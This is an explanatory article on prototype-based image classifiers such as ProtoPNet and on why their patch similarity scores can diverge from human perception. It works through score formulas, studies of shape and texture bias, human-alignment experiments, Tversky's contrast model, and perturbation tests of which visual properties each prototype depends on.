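# When Prototype Networks and People Disagree About Which Image Patches Look Alike

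## How a prototype network decides that two patches are alike

A prototype network is an image classifier that labels a photograph by comparing small regions of it, called patches, with patches from its training images. The comparison also serves as an explanation of the label, which is that part of the new photograph looks like part of a training image. Researchers proposed such networks as an alternative to ordinary neural networks, which output a label without a reason that a person can inspect. However, the network compares the patches as lists of numbers, while a person sees only the two pictures and may not find them alike.

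*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) describes a network in which one prototype, a stored patch used for comparison, came from a photograph of a Spotted Catbird and is green with dots. The network gave a high similarity score, its number for how closely two patches match, to a patch of a different colour on a bird of another species. A person looking for this prototype in a new photograph would probably look for something green. But when the researchers altered the images, they found that hue mattered little and that the score depended on texture, contrast and shape, which fits the fact that both patches are dotted. They call such a prototype "misleading" because its picture suggests one feature to a person while the network responds to another.

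Their network was a copy of ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the design in *This Looks Like That* (2018), and most later prototype networks modify part of it. Both teams trained on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species with 5,994 images for training and 5,794 for testing. Most studies of prototype networks use it. Telling two sparrows apart often depends on a detail of the head or wing, which a patch can show. CUB also includes the positions of 15 body parts, from beak to tail. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023), among other works, uses these positions to check whether a prototype consistently matches the same part of the bird.

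### From photograph to similarity score

ProtoPNet begins with a backbone, a neural network that turns the image into a grid of vectors. Chen and colleagues took their backbones from standard image classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and added two small layers. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph becomes a 7 by 7 grid. Each position in the grid holds a patch vector, a list of 128 numbers (256 or 512 in some versions), all between 0 and 1. The space of these vectors is called the latent space.

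A prototype is one more vector of the same length. ProtoPNet has ten for each species, so 2,000 for CUB. For every prototype and each of the 49 positions, the network computes the squared distance d²: it subtracts one vector from the other number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. Then it converts the distance into a similarity score,

score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where log is the natural logarithm and ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Some distances and the scores they produce, for two choices of ε:

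| Squared distance d² | Score with ε = 0.0001 | Score with ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| 0.001 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The constant ε matters only for near-perfect matches, and it sets the maximum score. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* uses the smaller value, which makes its maximum about 50% higher than with 0.0001. Scores fall quickly as the distance grows. A squared distance of 0.01, if it spreads evenly over 128 numbers, is a difference of less than 0.01 in each, yet it reduces the score to half the maximum. At a squared distance of 1, little of the score remains. The formula therefore distinguishes finely between nearly identical vectors but gives all others similar scores close to zero.

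For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. The location of that best match in the photograph does not affect the label.

Finally, the network computes a total for each species by multiplying every prototype's score by a weight and adding the results. It predicts the species with the highest total. The weights start at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. A final stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies mostly on what it has found in the image rather than on what it has ruled out.

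In Chen and colleagues' example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head in the test photograph scores 6.499 against a head prototype of its species, and the wing scores 4.392 against a wing prototype. If ε is 0.0001, those scores correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.0014 and 0.012. In another of their examples, a clay-coloured sparrow's best patch scores 3.954 against a head of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow (squared distances of about 0.019 and 0.31). The scores for these two similar brown birds differ because the vectors lie closer together in one comparison than in the other, and the explanation displays this as a difference in how alike the heads are.

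Training rewards correct labels and adds two terms to the objective. One pulls at least one patch vector of each training image towards a prototype of that image's species, and the other pushes patch vectors away from the prototypes of other species. Both terms use the species labels, and neither uses human judgements of which patches look alike.

### Projection and the picture of a prototype

For most of training, a prototype is a free vector that doesn't come from any image, so there is nothing to show a person. During projection, the network searches all training images of the prototype's species for the patch vector nearest to the prototype and replaces the prototype with it. That patch can then be shown as the prototype's picture. Two prototypes of one species can be replaced by the same patch vector. Nauta and colleagues found 63 pairs at distance zero among the 2,000 prototypes in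 their network.

Moving a prototype could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that images the network already classified correctly by a sufficient margin stay correctly classified if the prototypes move only a little. Early in training the prototypes can move further, and *This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024) notes that accuracy may then drop at each projection before it settles. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* recounts that several later networks omit projection because it harms accuracy. In those networks, a training patch used to illustrate a prototype is only near it.

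To produce the picture of a prototype, the network scores the prototype against all 49 positions of its source image, enlarges the map of scores to the size of that image, and crops the smallest rectangle that holds the top 5 percent of values. It draws a box on the test image in much the same way.

A person sees a rectangle of a photograph, with its colours, textures, outlines and some background, while the network compares the vector. Projection determines which patch the vector came from, but not which of the patch's visible properties the vector encodes.

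### Other formulas for the same idea

Papers write the score differently. Chen and colleagues square the distance, as do Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) when they restate the method in *Beyond L2*. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) print the formula with the plain distance in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. Both versions rank patches in the same order for a given prototype, since a smaller distance also has a smaller square. But two vectors at distance 0.1 score 4.6 with the square and 2.4 without it, so a reader should check which formula each paper uses before comparing their scores.

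Newer networks often drop this formula. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) lists fourteen related models, about half of which still use the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The main alternative is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Other networks treat a prototype as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with its own width, so at the same distance from a patch vector, a wide prototype can respond strongly where a narrow one barely responds.

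Researchers have favored cosine similarity mainly for practical reasons. Willard and colleagues found that it tended to give higher accuracy than Euclidean distance on all six backbones they tried. Moffett, Willard and colleagues report the same advantage in five prototype architectures in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*. They also report that people in a user study perceived the cosine prototypes as more similar by a ratio of 3 to 2.

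The choice of similarity measure also changes what counts as a match. Two patch vectors that point the same way but differ in length get a perfect cosine score, but the Euclidean distance between them is not zero. Two patches can therefore be alike in one network and unlike in another, even if the backbone's output is the same. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) leaves the choice of measure open in its general definition of a ProtoPNet. All of these formulas use only the vectors, not the original pixels.

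### What a matched pair invites a person to infer

A ProtoPNet explanation shows two image crops side by side with a similarity score. A viewer would naturally conclude that the network found the same feature in both, that this is the feature the viewer sees in common, and that another patch with that feature would also score high. Chen and colleagues encourage this reading by reasoning that a high score means the patch vector is close to the prototype, and that this closeness means the image contains a concept similar to the one the prototype represents.

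The formula guarantees only that a patch with a high score is close to the prototype in the network's latent space. The claim that close patches share a concept rests on examples. The patches nearest to one prototype are all heads of black-footed albatrosses, those nearest to another are all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers, and a prototype of a gull's foot retrieves feet. In general, most of the nearest patches reportedly come from the prototype's own species. This is decent evidence that the latent space groups body parts sensibly, but weaker evidence about what drives a score. Two heads of the same species share colour, texture and shape, so a network that responded to only one of the three would retrieve much the same patches.

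In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) express the viewer's difficulty as a question: "is it comparing the color or the shape?" The viewer often cannot tell from a single pair of crops.

Hoffmann and colleagues turned the expectation behind these pictures into a testable condition, that a ProtoPNet should score two image patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a human. They hold that the network's reasoning is interpretable only if it meets this condition. The similarity score must therefore agree with perceptual similarity, which is how alike two patches look to a person.

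Read literally, both sides of the condition are yes or no, but the score is a matter of degree, so anyone who tests the condition has to decide how high a score counts as "similar". Hoffmann and colleagues describe scores of 4 and above as very high in practice. To find redundant prototypes, Nauta and colleagues treated two prototypes of one species as alike if their latent distance was below 0.15, which ProtoPNet's formula converts to a score of about 3.8. The two figures are close if Hoffmann and colleagues' code squared the distance, as ProtoPNet does, but under the formula they print, a score of 4 requires a much smaller distance.

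The network's scores and a person's eye can come apart in three ways, and together these make up the similarity gap.

The network can give a high score to patches that look different, as in the catbird case. This mismatch is the easiest to catch because the explanation shows the viewer both patches.

A prototype network can give a low similarity score to patches that look the same to people. Hoffmann and colleagues produced such cases by compressing images in a way that people barely notice. Viewers are less likely to discover this kind of failure in ordinary use, because the explanation shows only the strongest matches and leaves out the ones the network missed.

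Finally, the network and the person can agree for different reasons. Nauta and colleagues show a white pelican prototype next to a clearly similar patch from another pelican photograph. Both patches show a white neck, an orange beak and a distinctive beak shape, and the viewer may find them alike because of one of these features while the score depends on another. The pair meets both halves of the two-way condition, so a tally of agreements would count it as a success. The difference would appear only on another pair, such as two beaks with the same shape but different colours, where it would become one of the two open disagreements. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from their compression examples that people and ProtoPNets find patches similar "mostly for different reasons", but they had selected those examples because the experiment succeeded.

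An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model actually computed. Many popular methods explain a finished network from outside, and *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2022) argues that such explanations may not be faithful because they play no part in the prediction. Prototype networks have a better claim to faithfulness, because the scores they display are the ones that produce the label. Willard and colleagues say that a user can audit each part of the reasoning as "a visible comparison followed by a simple product and sum of numbers". The user can check the product and sum with a calculator, but can see only the two crops being compared, not the subtraction that yields d², which involves 128 unnamed numbers.

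Simulatability is a person's ability to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. This is harder than checking the arithmetic afterwards. Suppose someone sees the green catbird prototype and the patch of another colour, and has to guess the score before seeing it. If they judge by colour, they will guess too low, even though the score they are then shown is exactly the one the network used.

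## Why a trained network's similarity can differ from human perception

Nothing in the training of a prototype network ties a similarity score to how two patches look. Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet by minimising the sum

cross-entropy + λ₁ · cluster cost + λ₂ · separation cost.

Cross-entropy is a standard penalty for wrong labels. The cluster cost pulls a patch vector from each image towards a prototype of its own species, and the separation cost pushes patch vectors away from the prototypes of other species. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of these two costs.

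All three terms depend only on vectors and species labels, so encoding a property that separates the species lowers their total, whether or not a person would notice that property. If a property is obvious to people but varies as much within a species as between species, encoding it doesn't help predict the labels and tends to push patch vectors away from their own prototypes.

When two species look alike, training favours similarity scores that differ from human perception. The heads of a clay-coloured sparrow and a Brewer's sparrow look much alike, yet the separation cost falls as the patch vectors of one move away from the prototypes of the other. Chen and colleagues intended this, because they wanted each prototype to capture something characteristic of one species and absent from the rest. A birdwatcher who learns to tell the two heads apart can still see that they are alike.

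The training objective also allows the network to learn human-like similarity. If a yellow wing stripe distinguishes a species, the network and a birdwatcher may both rely on it. The two kinds of similarity can therefore differ, but how often they do has to be measured.

### An example with two features

Imagine a network whose vectors encode only two properties of a patch, its hue and the strength of its stripes. Stripes separate the species well, while hue varies within each species. Training could then produce a distance such as

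d² = 0.0025 · (hue difference)² + 4 · (stripe difference)²,

where a hue difference of 2 means opposite hues. The table compares it with the distance for an imaginary viewer who gives both properties a weight of 1. All scores use ProtoPNet's formula with ε = 0.0001.

| Pair of patches | Network's d² | Network's score | Viewer's d² | Viewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite hues, equal stripes | 0.01 | 4.6 | 4 | 0.22 |
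| Equal hue, stripe difference 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Equal hue, stripe difference 0.05 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0025 | 6.0 |

In this network, a green patch and a red patch with the same stripes get a similarity score of 4.6, which Hoffmann and colleagues would call very high. Two green patches whose stripes differ by 0.5 score 0.69, but the viewer would rank them as the more similar pair. Opposite hues lower the network's score no more than a stripe difference of 0.05 does.

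Projection would not change the weights 0.0025 and 4, and the prototype's picture would show a hue and some stripes but not the weights.

### Texture, colour and shape

The best-known evidence that real networks weigh visual properties differently from people is the cue-conflict experiment by Geirhos and colleagues (2019). Each image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the skin of an elephant. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the set as 1,280 images from 16 categories. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People answered mostly by shape. Standard networks such as ResNet-50, a common image classifier, favoured the texture on 70 to 80 percent of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences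 in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

Later work has found several faults in the design. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture also filled the background, so it covered more area than the shape. People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams* found that removing the background texture increased ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as special training against texture had increased it in other networks. Kim and colleagues add that the ratio doesn't show how often a network recognises anything, since 8% correct by shape and 2% by texture gives the same result as 80% and 20%.

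Kim and colleagues built a new test in which each image shows only a shape or only a texture. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images. The new figure measures how well the network uses each cue alone, not which cue it relies on more when both are present. It also depends on the 20 categories, which the researchers chose for their distinctive shapes or textures.

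Burgert and colleagues took 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories and weakened one property at a time, rather than putting properties in conflict. They cut each image into tiles and shuffled them to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine texture, or removed colour. Twenty people and twelve networks then classified the altered images. The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept.

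| | Shape disrupted, 3 × 3 tiles | Shape disrupted, 6 × 6 tiles | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer design | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

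The basic ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy when images were cut into small tiles and shuffled, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. This is a fair reason to reject the old claim that they depend mainly on texture. But smoothing the texture reduced this network's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by only about a fiftieth, so the two still differ in how they use texture. Some of that difference may come from the processing itself, since filters and tile edges leave marks that were absent from the network's training images.

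Newer models come closer to people here, and CLIP nearly matches them in every column. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in every version they tested of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the same tendency after training modelled on the development of human sight, though it measures shape bias with the disputed ratio. Chen and colleagues used the older VGG, ResNet and DenseNet designs as backbones.

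In a second experiment, Burgert and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 design and the basic training recipe but changed the images and labels. Networks for everyday photographs depended most on shape. Most networks for medical images lost a lot of accuracy without colour, and those for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than the others did. The same design therefore came to use different properties depending on what separated the classes, as one would expect if any useful feature can satisfy the training objective.

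### Choosing the odd one out

Classification tests show which properties a network uses to name an object, but a prototype network's explanations are based on similarity. Psychologists measure similarity with the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one least similar to the other two. Researchers can compute a network's choice by finding the two images whose vectors are most similar and picking the third.

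People often disagree with each other on this task. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) cites an estimate that no method could predict individual choices more than about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The estimate is based on 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. A mismatch between a network and one viewer therefore means little unless we know whether other viewers agree with that person.

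In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared people with VGG-16, one of the backbones that Chen and colleagues used. They reduced 4.7 million human choices to 68 dimensions and 20 million network choices to 70. Raters who did not know whether a dimension came from people or the network then judged whether it was visual, such as "round" or "green", semantic, such as "food-related", or mixed. Semantic dimensions dominated the human choices, while visual and mixed ones mattered more in the network.

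The two sets of similarities were moderately correlated (0.55), but in a sizable fraction of cases the person and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions. One network dimension that appeared to represent animals also responded strongly to cages and mesh, which the researchers discovered by examining where it differed from its human counterpart. However, the photographs showed whole objects. A person comparing two crops of feathers has less semantic information to use, so people's greater reliance on semantic dimensions may be less pronounced for patches.

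The size of the gap also depends on how closely related the images are. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected people's similarity judgements on sets of three images. When two images came from one category and the third from another, networks trained to assign labels or to match images with captions agreed with people 82 to 94% of the time, about as well as people agreed with each other (89%). The other networks did worse, and one trained to write captions reached 70%. When all three images came from broadly different categories, the networks agreed with people 36 to 57% of the time, while people agreed with each other 62% of the time. One network placed lizards near plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. When all three images came from a single category, the case closest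 to comparing birds with birds, most networks reached 46 to 58%, compared with 66% for people. The networks agreed best with people when the task resembled their training. Further training on human similarity judgements raised the weaker results.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), the most recent comparison, covers 45 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It uses both objects and plain colour swatches, and the swatches remove meaning from the comparison. The figures below give the share of triplets on which a model made the typical human choice.

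| | Colour swatches | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Always naming the same position | 35% | 39% |
| ResNet-50 | 52% | 43% |
| CLIP | 51% | 50% |
| DINOv2 | 70% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32% | 41% |

GPT-5.5 is closer to people than any of the older networks on both tasks, but progress is uneven. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 75% on the colour swatches, while the later Gemini 3.5 Flash did no better than guessing. Accuracy also does not guarantee likeness to people. In a test with silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models named the objects more accurately than people did, but only four of those 34 matched people in which images they got wrong as closely as people match one another. A model can also be close to people in one respect and not in another. CLIP nearly matches them in Burgert and colleagues' tests but does no better than ResNet-50 on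 colour swatches.

### Tversky's account of similarity

Better weights might bring a network's distances closer to human judgements, but human similarity may not behave like a distance at all. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) argues against treating it as one. A distance is the same in both directions, yet people judge North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea, and an ellipse more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse. Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so if A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C. But Jamaica resembles Cuba (both are in the Caribbean) and Cuba resembled Soviet Russia (in politics), while Jamaica and Russia had little in common.

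In place of distance, Tversky proposed the contrast model. It treats an object as a set of features and defines the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = θ · f(A ∩ B) − α · f(A − B) − β · f(B − A).

Here A ∩ B is the set of features that objects a and b share, A − B is the set that only a has, and B − A is the set that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and the weights θ, α and β set how much shared features raise similarity and distinctive ones lower it.

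Suppose a faintly marked wing patch a and a boldly marked patch b share features with a prominence of 3. The features found only in a add up to 1, and those found only in b add up to 4. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of a to b is 3 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.4, and the similarity of b to a is 3 − 3.2 − 0.2 = −0.4. The faint patch is more similar to the bold one than the bold one is to it, because the first patch's distinctive features count for more.

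"This looks like that" is such a directional statement, with the test patch as "this" and the prototype as "that". In ProtoPNet, swapping the two vectors leaves d² unchanged. ProtoPNet also gives every pair of identical vectors the maximum score, whether they come from blank sky or an ornate head. Under the contrast model, the similarity of two patches with identical features is θ · f(A), which is higher for the ornate head than for blank sky.

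Tversky also held that the weights depend on context, since people pick out the features that matter for the task at hand. In one of his experiments, people chose which of three faces was most like a neutral face. The choices always included one frowning and one smiling face, and people chose the frowning one more often when the third was also smiling. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated this experiment and a similar one with countries, and found an average effect of 4.75%. The effect vanished when they asked people to rank the options. When two of the faces are smiling, people who think a neutral face resembles a smiling one split their votes between them, so the frowning face can be chosen more often even if no one sees it as more similar to the neutral face. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that context changes the weights.

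*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence for context. In its example of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe, a model with fixed similarities made the dog the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. People who had a picture of a deer as their reference left out the canoe. Letting the reference image change the weights improved the prediction of human choices by up to 15%. Part of this gain is due to how the data were collected, because people had originally picked the images most like the reference, and a model without the reference lacked half of the comparison.

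Geometric models can be adjusted to meet some of this criticism. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances fit human judgements well if the weights of the dimensions can change with context, as Born and colleagues note. ProtoPNet's weights can't change in this way, because they are the same for every comparison once training ends. Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025) instead built network layers on the contrast model in *Tversky Neural Networks*. For matched patches, though, asymmetry is probably a smaller problem than badly chosen weights. A symmetric distance can still rank most pairs roughly as people do, whereas the weights in the two-feature example reverse the order.

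### From networks in general to a single prototype

These studies give reason to distrust a prototype's picture, but we can't tell from them which prototypes are misleading. Most of them used whole photographs of everyday objects, while a prototype responds to one patch of a bird. Chen and colleagues also continue to train the backbone on bird labels, so a property that mattered little for telling cars from dogs may become important for telling sparrows apart.

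Prototypes within one network also differ in which image properties affect their similarity scores. Nauta and colleagues found that the match between their white pelican prototype and another pelican depended mainly on hue and beak shape, while hue hardly affected the match with the spotted catbird prototype. The average effect of hue across the whole network would not accurately describe either prototype. To find out what affects a particular score, a researcher has to change one property of the image and compute the score again.

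## Tests that change colour, texture, shape or contrast

Nauta and colleagues, who found the misleading catbird prototype, developed a method to test which visual properties a similarity score depends on. They alter one property of a photograph, run the altered copy through the network and record how far the score falls. A large fall means the score depended on that property. If they turn a blue bird purple and it still matches a prototype of a blue wing almost as well, hue contributed little to the match.

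### The five edits

Nauta and colleagues chose the properties based on research on human vision. They took hue, saturation, contrast and shape from data visualisation specialists' ranking of the visual properties that people read most effectively in a chart. They left out size, position and angle because image networks are largely insensitive to them, and overall brightness because people recognise objects in both weak and strong daylight. The ranking covers simple marks such as dots and triangles, which have no texture, so the researchers added texture themselves.

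| Property | Edit | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | Turn the hue of every pixel round the colour circle | 0.1 of a full turn |
| Saturation | Blend the image with a grey version of itself | 0.7 |
| Contrast | Blend the image with one uniform grey, its average brightness | 0.45 |
| Shape | Shift the pixels along a sine wave, horizontally and vertically | Not reported |
| Texture | Smooth away fine detail with a denoising filter | Filter strength 4 |

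The first three settings belong to ColorJitter, a function in the PyTorch library. Given a single number, ColorJitter picks a random strength around the original, so 0.45 could raise or lower the contrast. Nauta and colleagues describe only lowered contrast and saturation, which suggests they used fixed strengths. Anyone who repeats the experiment should check this in the original code.

The edits have to be about equally strong, or the property with the strongest edit would look the most important. There is no obvious way to say how much warping equals a given change of hue, so Nauta and colleagues measured each edit by its effect on the network. They ran the original and edited training images through the backbone and tuned each edit until the vectors moved by a mean distance of 0.0002. They measured distance with the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences between corresponding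 numbers. They chose 0.0002 by experiment, so that a person could clearly see the change while the edited image's vectors stayed close to the original's. Stronger edits might produce images unlike anything in the training data, on which a network can behave erratically.

The 0.0002 figure is presumably an average over the individual numbers in the grid. If a patch vector moved by only 0.0002 in total, the score from ProtoPNet's formula with ε = 0.0001 would change by at most 0.02, far less than the effects Nauta and colleagues report.

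### Local and global importance scores

The local importance score describes one property, one prototype and one photograph. It is the original similarity score minus the score after the edit:

local score = g − ĝ.

If a patch scores 4 against a prototype before the hue edit and 2.5 after it, the local score for hue is 1.5. In ProtoPNet's formula, this drop corresponds to a rise in squared distance from about 0.019 to about 0.089. The local score is negative when an edit brings the patch closer to the prototype.

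Both scores must come from the same position. ProtoPNet normally keeps the best score from 49 positions, and after an edit the best match may be somewhere else. Suppose a hue edit lowers the score of the original best patch from 4 to 2.5, and that of its neighbour only from 3.8 to 3.4. Hue has an importance of 1.5 at the fixed position, but only 0.6 if the network searches again and picks the neighbour. Searching again can never make the importance larger, because the new best score is at least as high as the score at the old position.

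A local score explains one match. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues combine the local scores from all the training images, giving more weight to images in which the prototype found a good match:

global score = sum of (local score × g) / sum of g.

Take three training images. The prototype is clearly present in the first, partly matches the second and is absent from the third.

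| Image | Original score | Fall after the hue edit | Score × fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype clearly present | 4 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Partial match | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Prototype absent | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The global score for hue is 6.8 / 6.2, or about 1.10. The plain mean of the three falls is 1.9 / 3, or about 0.63. The third image lowers the plain mean although it contains no information about hue. Similarity to a beak prototype can't fall much in a photograph that had no similar beak to begin with.

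Weighting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. CUB has 5,994 training images, about 30 for each species. Suppose a prototype scores 4 on the 30 images of one species, where the hue effect is 1.5, and 0.2 on the other 5,964, where there is no effect. The plain mean would be 0.0075 and the weighted mean 0.14, still less than a tenth of the effect in the images that show the part. Many other birds would match partly, so the real numbers would differ. But a prototype of a rare feature will tend to have lower global scores than a prototype of a common one, even if both depend equally on hue wherever they appear. The five properties can still be compared within one prototype, since they share the same weights.

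The score formula also affects the local scores, because the same small movement lowers the score much more near a perfect match. If a patch vector identical to the prototype moves by 0.03, its score drops by about 2.3. If a patch at a squared distance of 0.1 moves the same distance directly away from the prototype, its score drops by only about 0.16. A local score of 2 for hue on a near-perfect match therefore doesn't mean that hue matters more there than in a weaker match with a local score of 0.5. The safest comparison is between the five properties for one prototype and one patch.

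### What the scores showed about bird prototypes

Nauta and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on CUB with a DenseNet-121 backbone and the usual 2,000 prototypes. Its accuracy was 78.3%, slightly below the 80.2% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Nauta and colleagues could not explain the difference, but this accuracy is high enough for studying prototypes. The five edited copies of each test image yield 10,000 local scores, five for every prototype. Because there are so many, global scores are also needed, and these were computed from the training images.

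Most global scores were positive, so weakening a property usually lowered the similarity. Saturation and contrast had small effects that varied little between prototypes. The effects of shape and texture varied much more, and those of hue varied the most. Each of these three properties matters a great deal to some prototypes and hardly at all to others. Knowing that the network uses colour is therefore not enough to identify which of its 2,000 prototypes depend on it.

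The scores for many prototypes agreed with what a person would guess from the picture. For example, one prototype with a conspicuous yellow patch depended mainly on hue, both in general and in the individual matches that Nauta and colleagues examined. The method is more useful where the guess would be wrong, and Nauta and colleagues discuss three such cases.

The first is the catbird prototype, which depended on texture, contrast and shape more than on hue.

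Another prototype shows a webbed foot, which a person would probably take to represent swimming birds. Hue had the highest global importance score for this prototype, and shape had a low one. Nauta and colleagues then looked up the test images of other species that matched the prototype most strongly, and found birds with red feet that were not necessarily webbed.

The third prototype shows a red eye. Hue had a fairly low score, about the same as shape, and the best matches from other species included birds with black eyes. These matches shared the prototype's pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye. A user who believed that the prototype stood for a red eye might conclude that the network had made a mistake when a black-eyed bird scored highly.

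The webbed foot and the red eye are the best evidence in the paper because two kinds of test support the same conclusion. The importance scores come from edited images, while the high-scoring birds are unedited photographs. If the importance scores were an accident of the editing, the high-scoring birds would be unlikely to have red feet. But Nauta and colleagues picked these prototypes as illustrations and don't report how many of the 2,000 are misleading. Counting them would require people to say what they expect from each picture.

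Prototypes that look alike can also depend on different properties. In the white pelican example, four prototypes look much the same to a person, but one depends mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture. Someone who sees all four matches in an explanation might think the same evidence has been counted four times, although the network is responding to different aspects of the bird.

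The same prototype can match different photographs for different reasons. Nauta and colleagues show a prototype whose highest global score was for shape, but some of its high-scoring test images resembled it more because of hue, texture or contrast. A global score is an average, so a label such as "this prototype means shape" may be wrong for the match a user is looking at.

Nauta and colleagues also used the scores to look for redundant prototypes. Of the 9,000 possible pairs of prototypes from the same species, 93 were close in latent space but not identical. Most of these pairs had similar global scores, which suggests that one of the two prototypes adds little, though a few pairs differed clearly. They call the 93 pairs "visually similar", but they selected them by the network's own distance. The pairs are weaker evidence than the pelican example, because two prototypes with nearly the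 same vector will tend to respond to an edit in nearly the same way.

### Problems with the edits

The strength of the edits depends on the network, which limits what the scores can show. To move the vectors by the required 0.0002, the researchers would have to shift the hue much further for a network that hardly responds to hue than for one that is sensitive to colour. Both networks might then show a similar average importance for hue. The scores can still show that one prototype depends on hue more than another does, but they are a poor basis for saying that a network as a whole relies more on hue than on contrast, because the calibration has already evened out part of that difference.

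The hue edit is also modest. A tenth of a turn is 36 degrees, which is enough to turn blue into purple but would turn pure green only into a yellowish or bluish green. By itself, the catbird prototype's low hue score therefore shows only that the match holds when one green changes to another. The evidence that a brown or red patch would score as high comes from the real patch of a different colour that scored highly.

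An edit has little effect on a patch that lacks the property it changes. Changing the hue of a white, grey or black pixel leaves it as it was, and smoothing a plain patch does almost nothing. A prototype of a black-and-white wing will therefore get a low hue score even if the network would reject a red-and-white one. A low hue score has at least two possible causes: the network ignores hue, or the patch had little hue to change. Looking at the patch will often show which is more likely. Adding colour to a colourless patch would be a better test, but it isn't one of the five edits.

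Nauta and colleagues also acknowledge that their method treats the five properties as separate, although the edits affect more than one at a time. Denoising can soften an outline as well as remove texture. Warping bends the fine lines of a feather along with the silhouette, and lowering contrast makes texture fainter. They tried to keep these overlaps small and left measuring them to future work.

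Changing one property at a time can also miss a property that has a substitute. Suppose a patch matches a prototype if it has either the right hue or the right texture. Changing only one leaves the other to support the match, so both importance scores would be close to zero, although changing the two together would destroy the similarity. The published results don't show how common this is. Editing pairs of properties would reveal it, but would require ten more edited copies of each image.

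The edits change the whole photograph, but the explanation shows only a small rectangle. In a deep network such as DenseNet-121, a patch vector also takes in information from the surrounding image, so a fall in the score after a hue edit might come partly from the colour of the branch behind the bird. A researcher could combine the edits with methods that trace a score back to individual pixels to find out which property affected the score and where in the image.

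### Problems with the evaluation

Nauta and colleagues state that nobody knows the true importance of a property in a network trained on bird photographs, so an importance score can't be checked against it. They also decline to ask people what matters in a prototype, since people would report their own perception and the method is supposed to describe what the network responds to.

Artificial images partly solve this problem, because the researcher decides which features distinguish the classes. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) recommend such images for checking whether the picture of a prototype shows the right thing. The images would also work for testing importance scores. A researcher could draw birds that differ only in hue, train a network until it makes almost no errors, and see whether hue gets the highest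 score.

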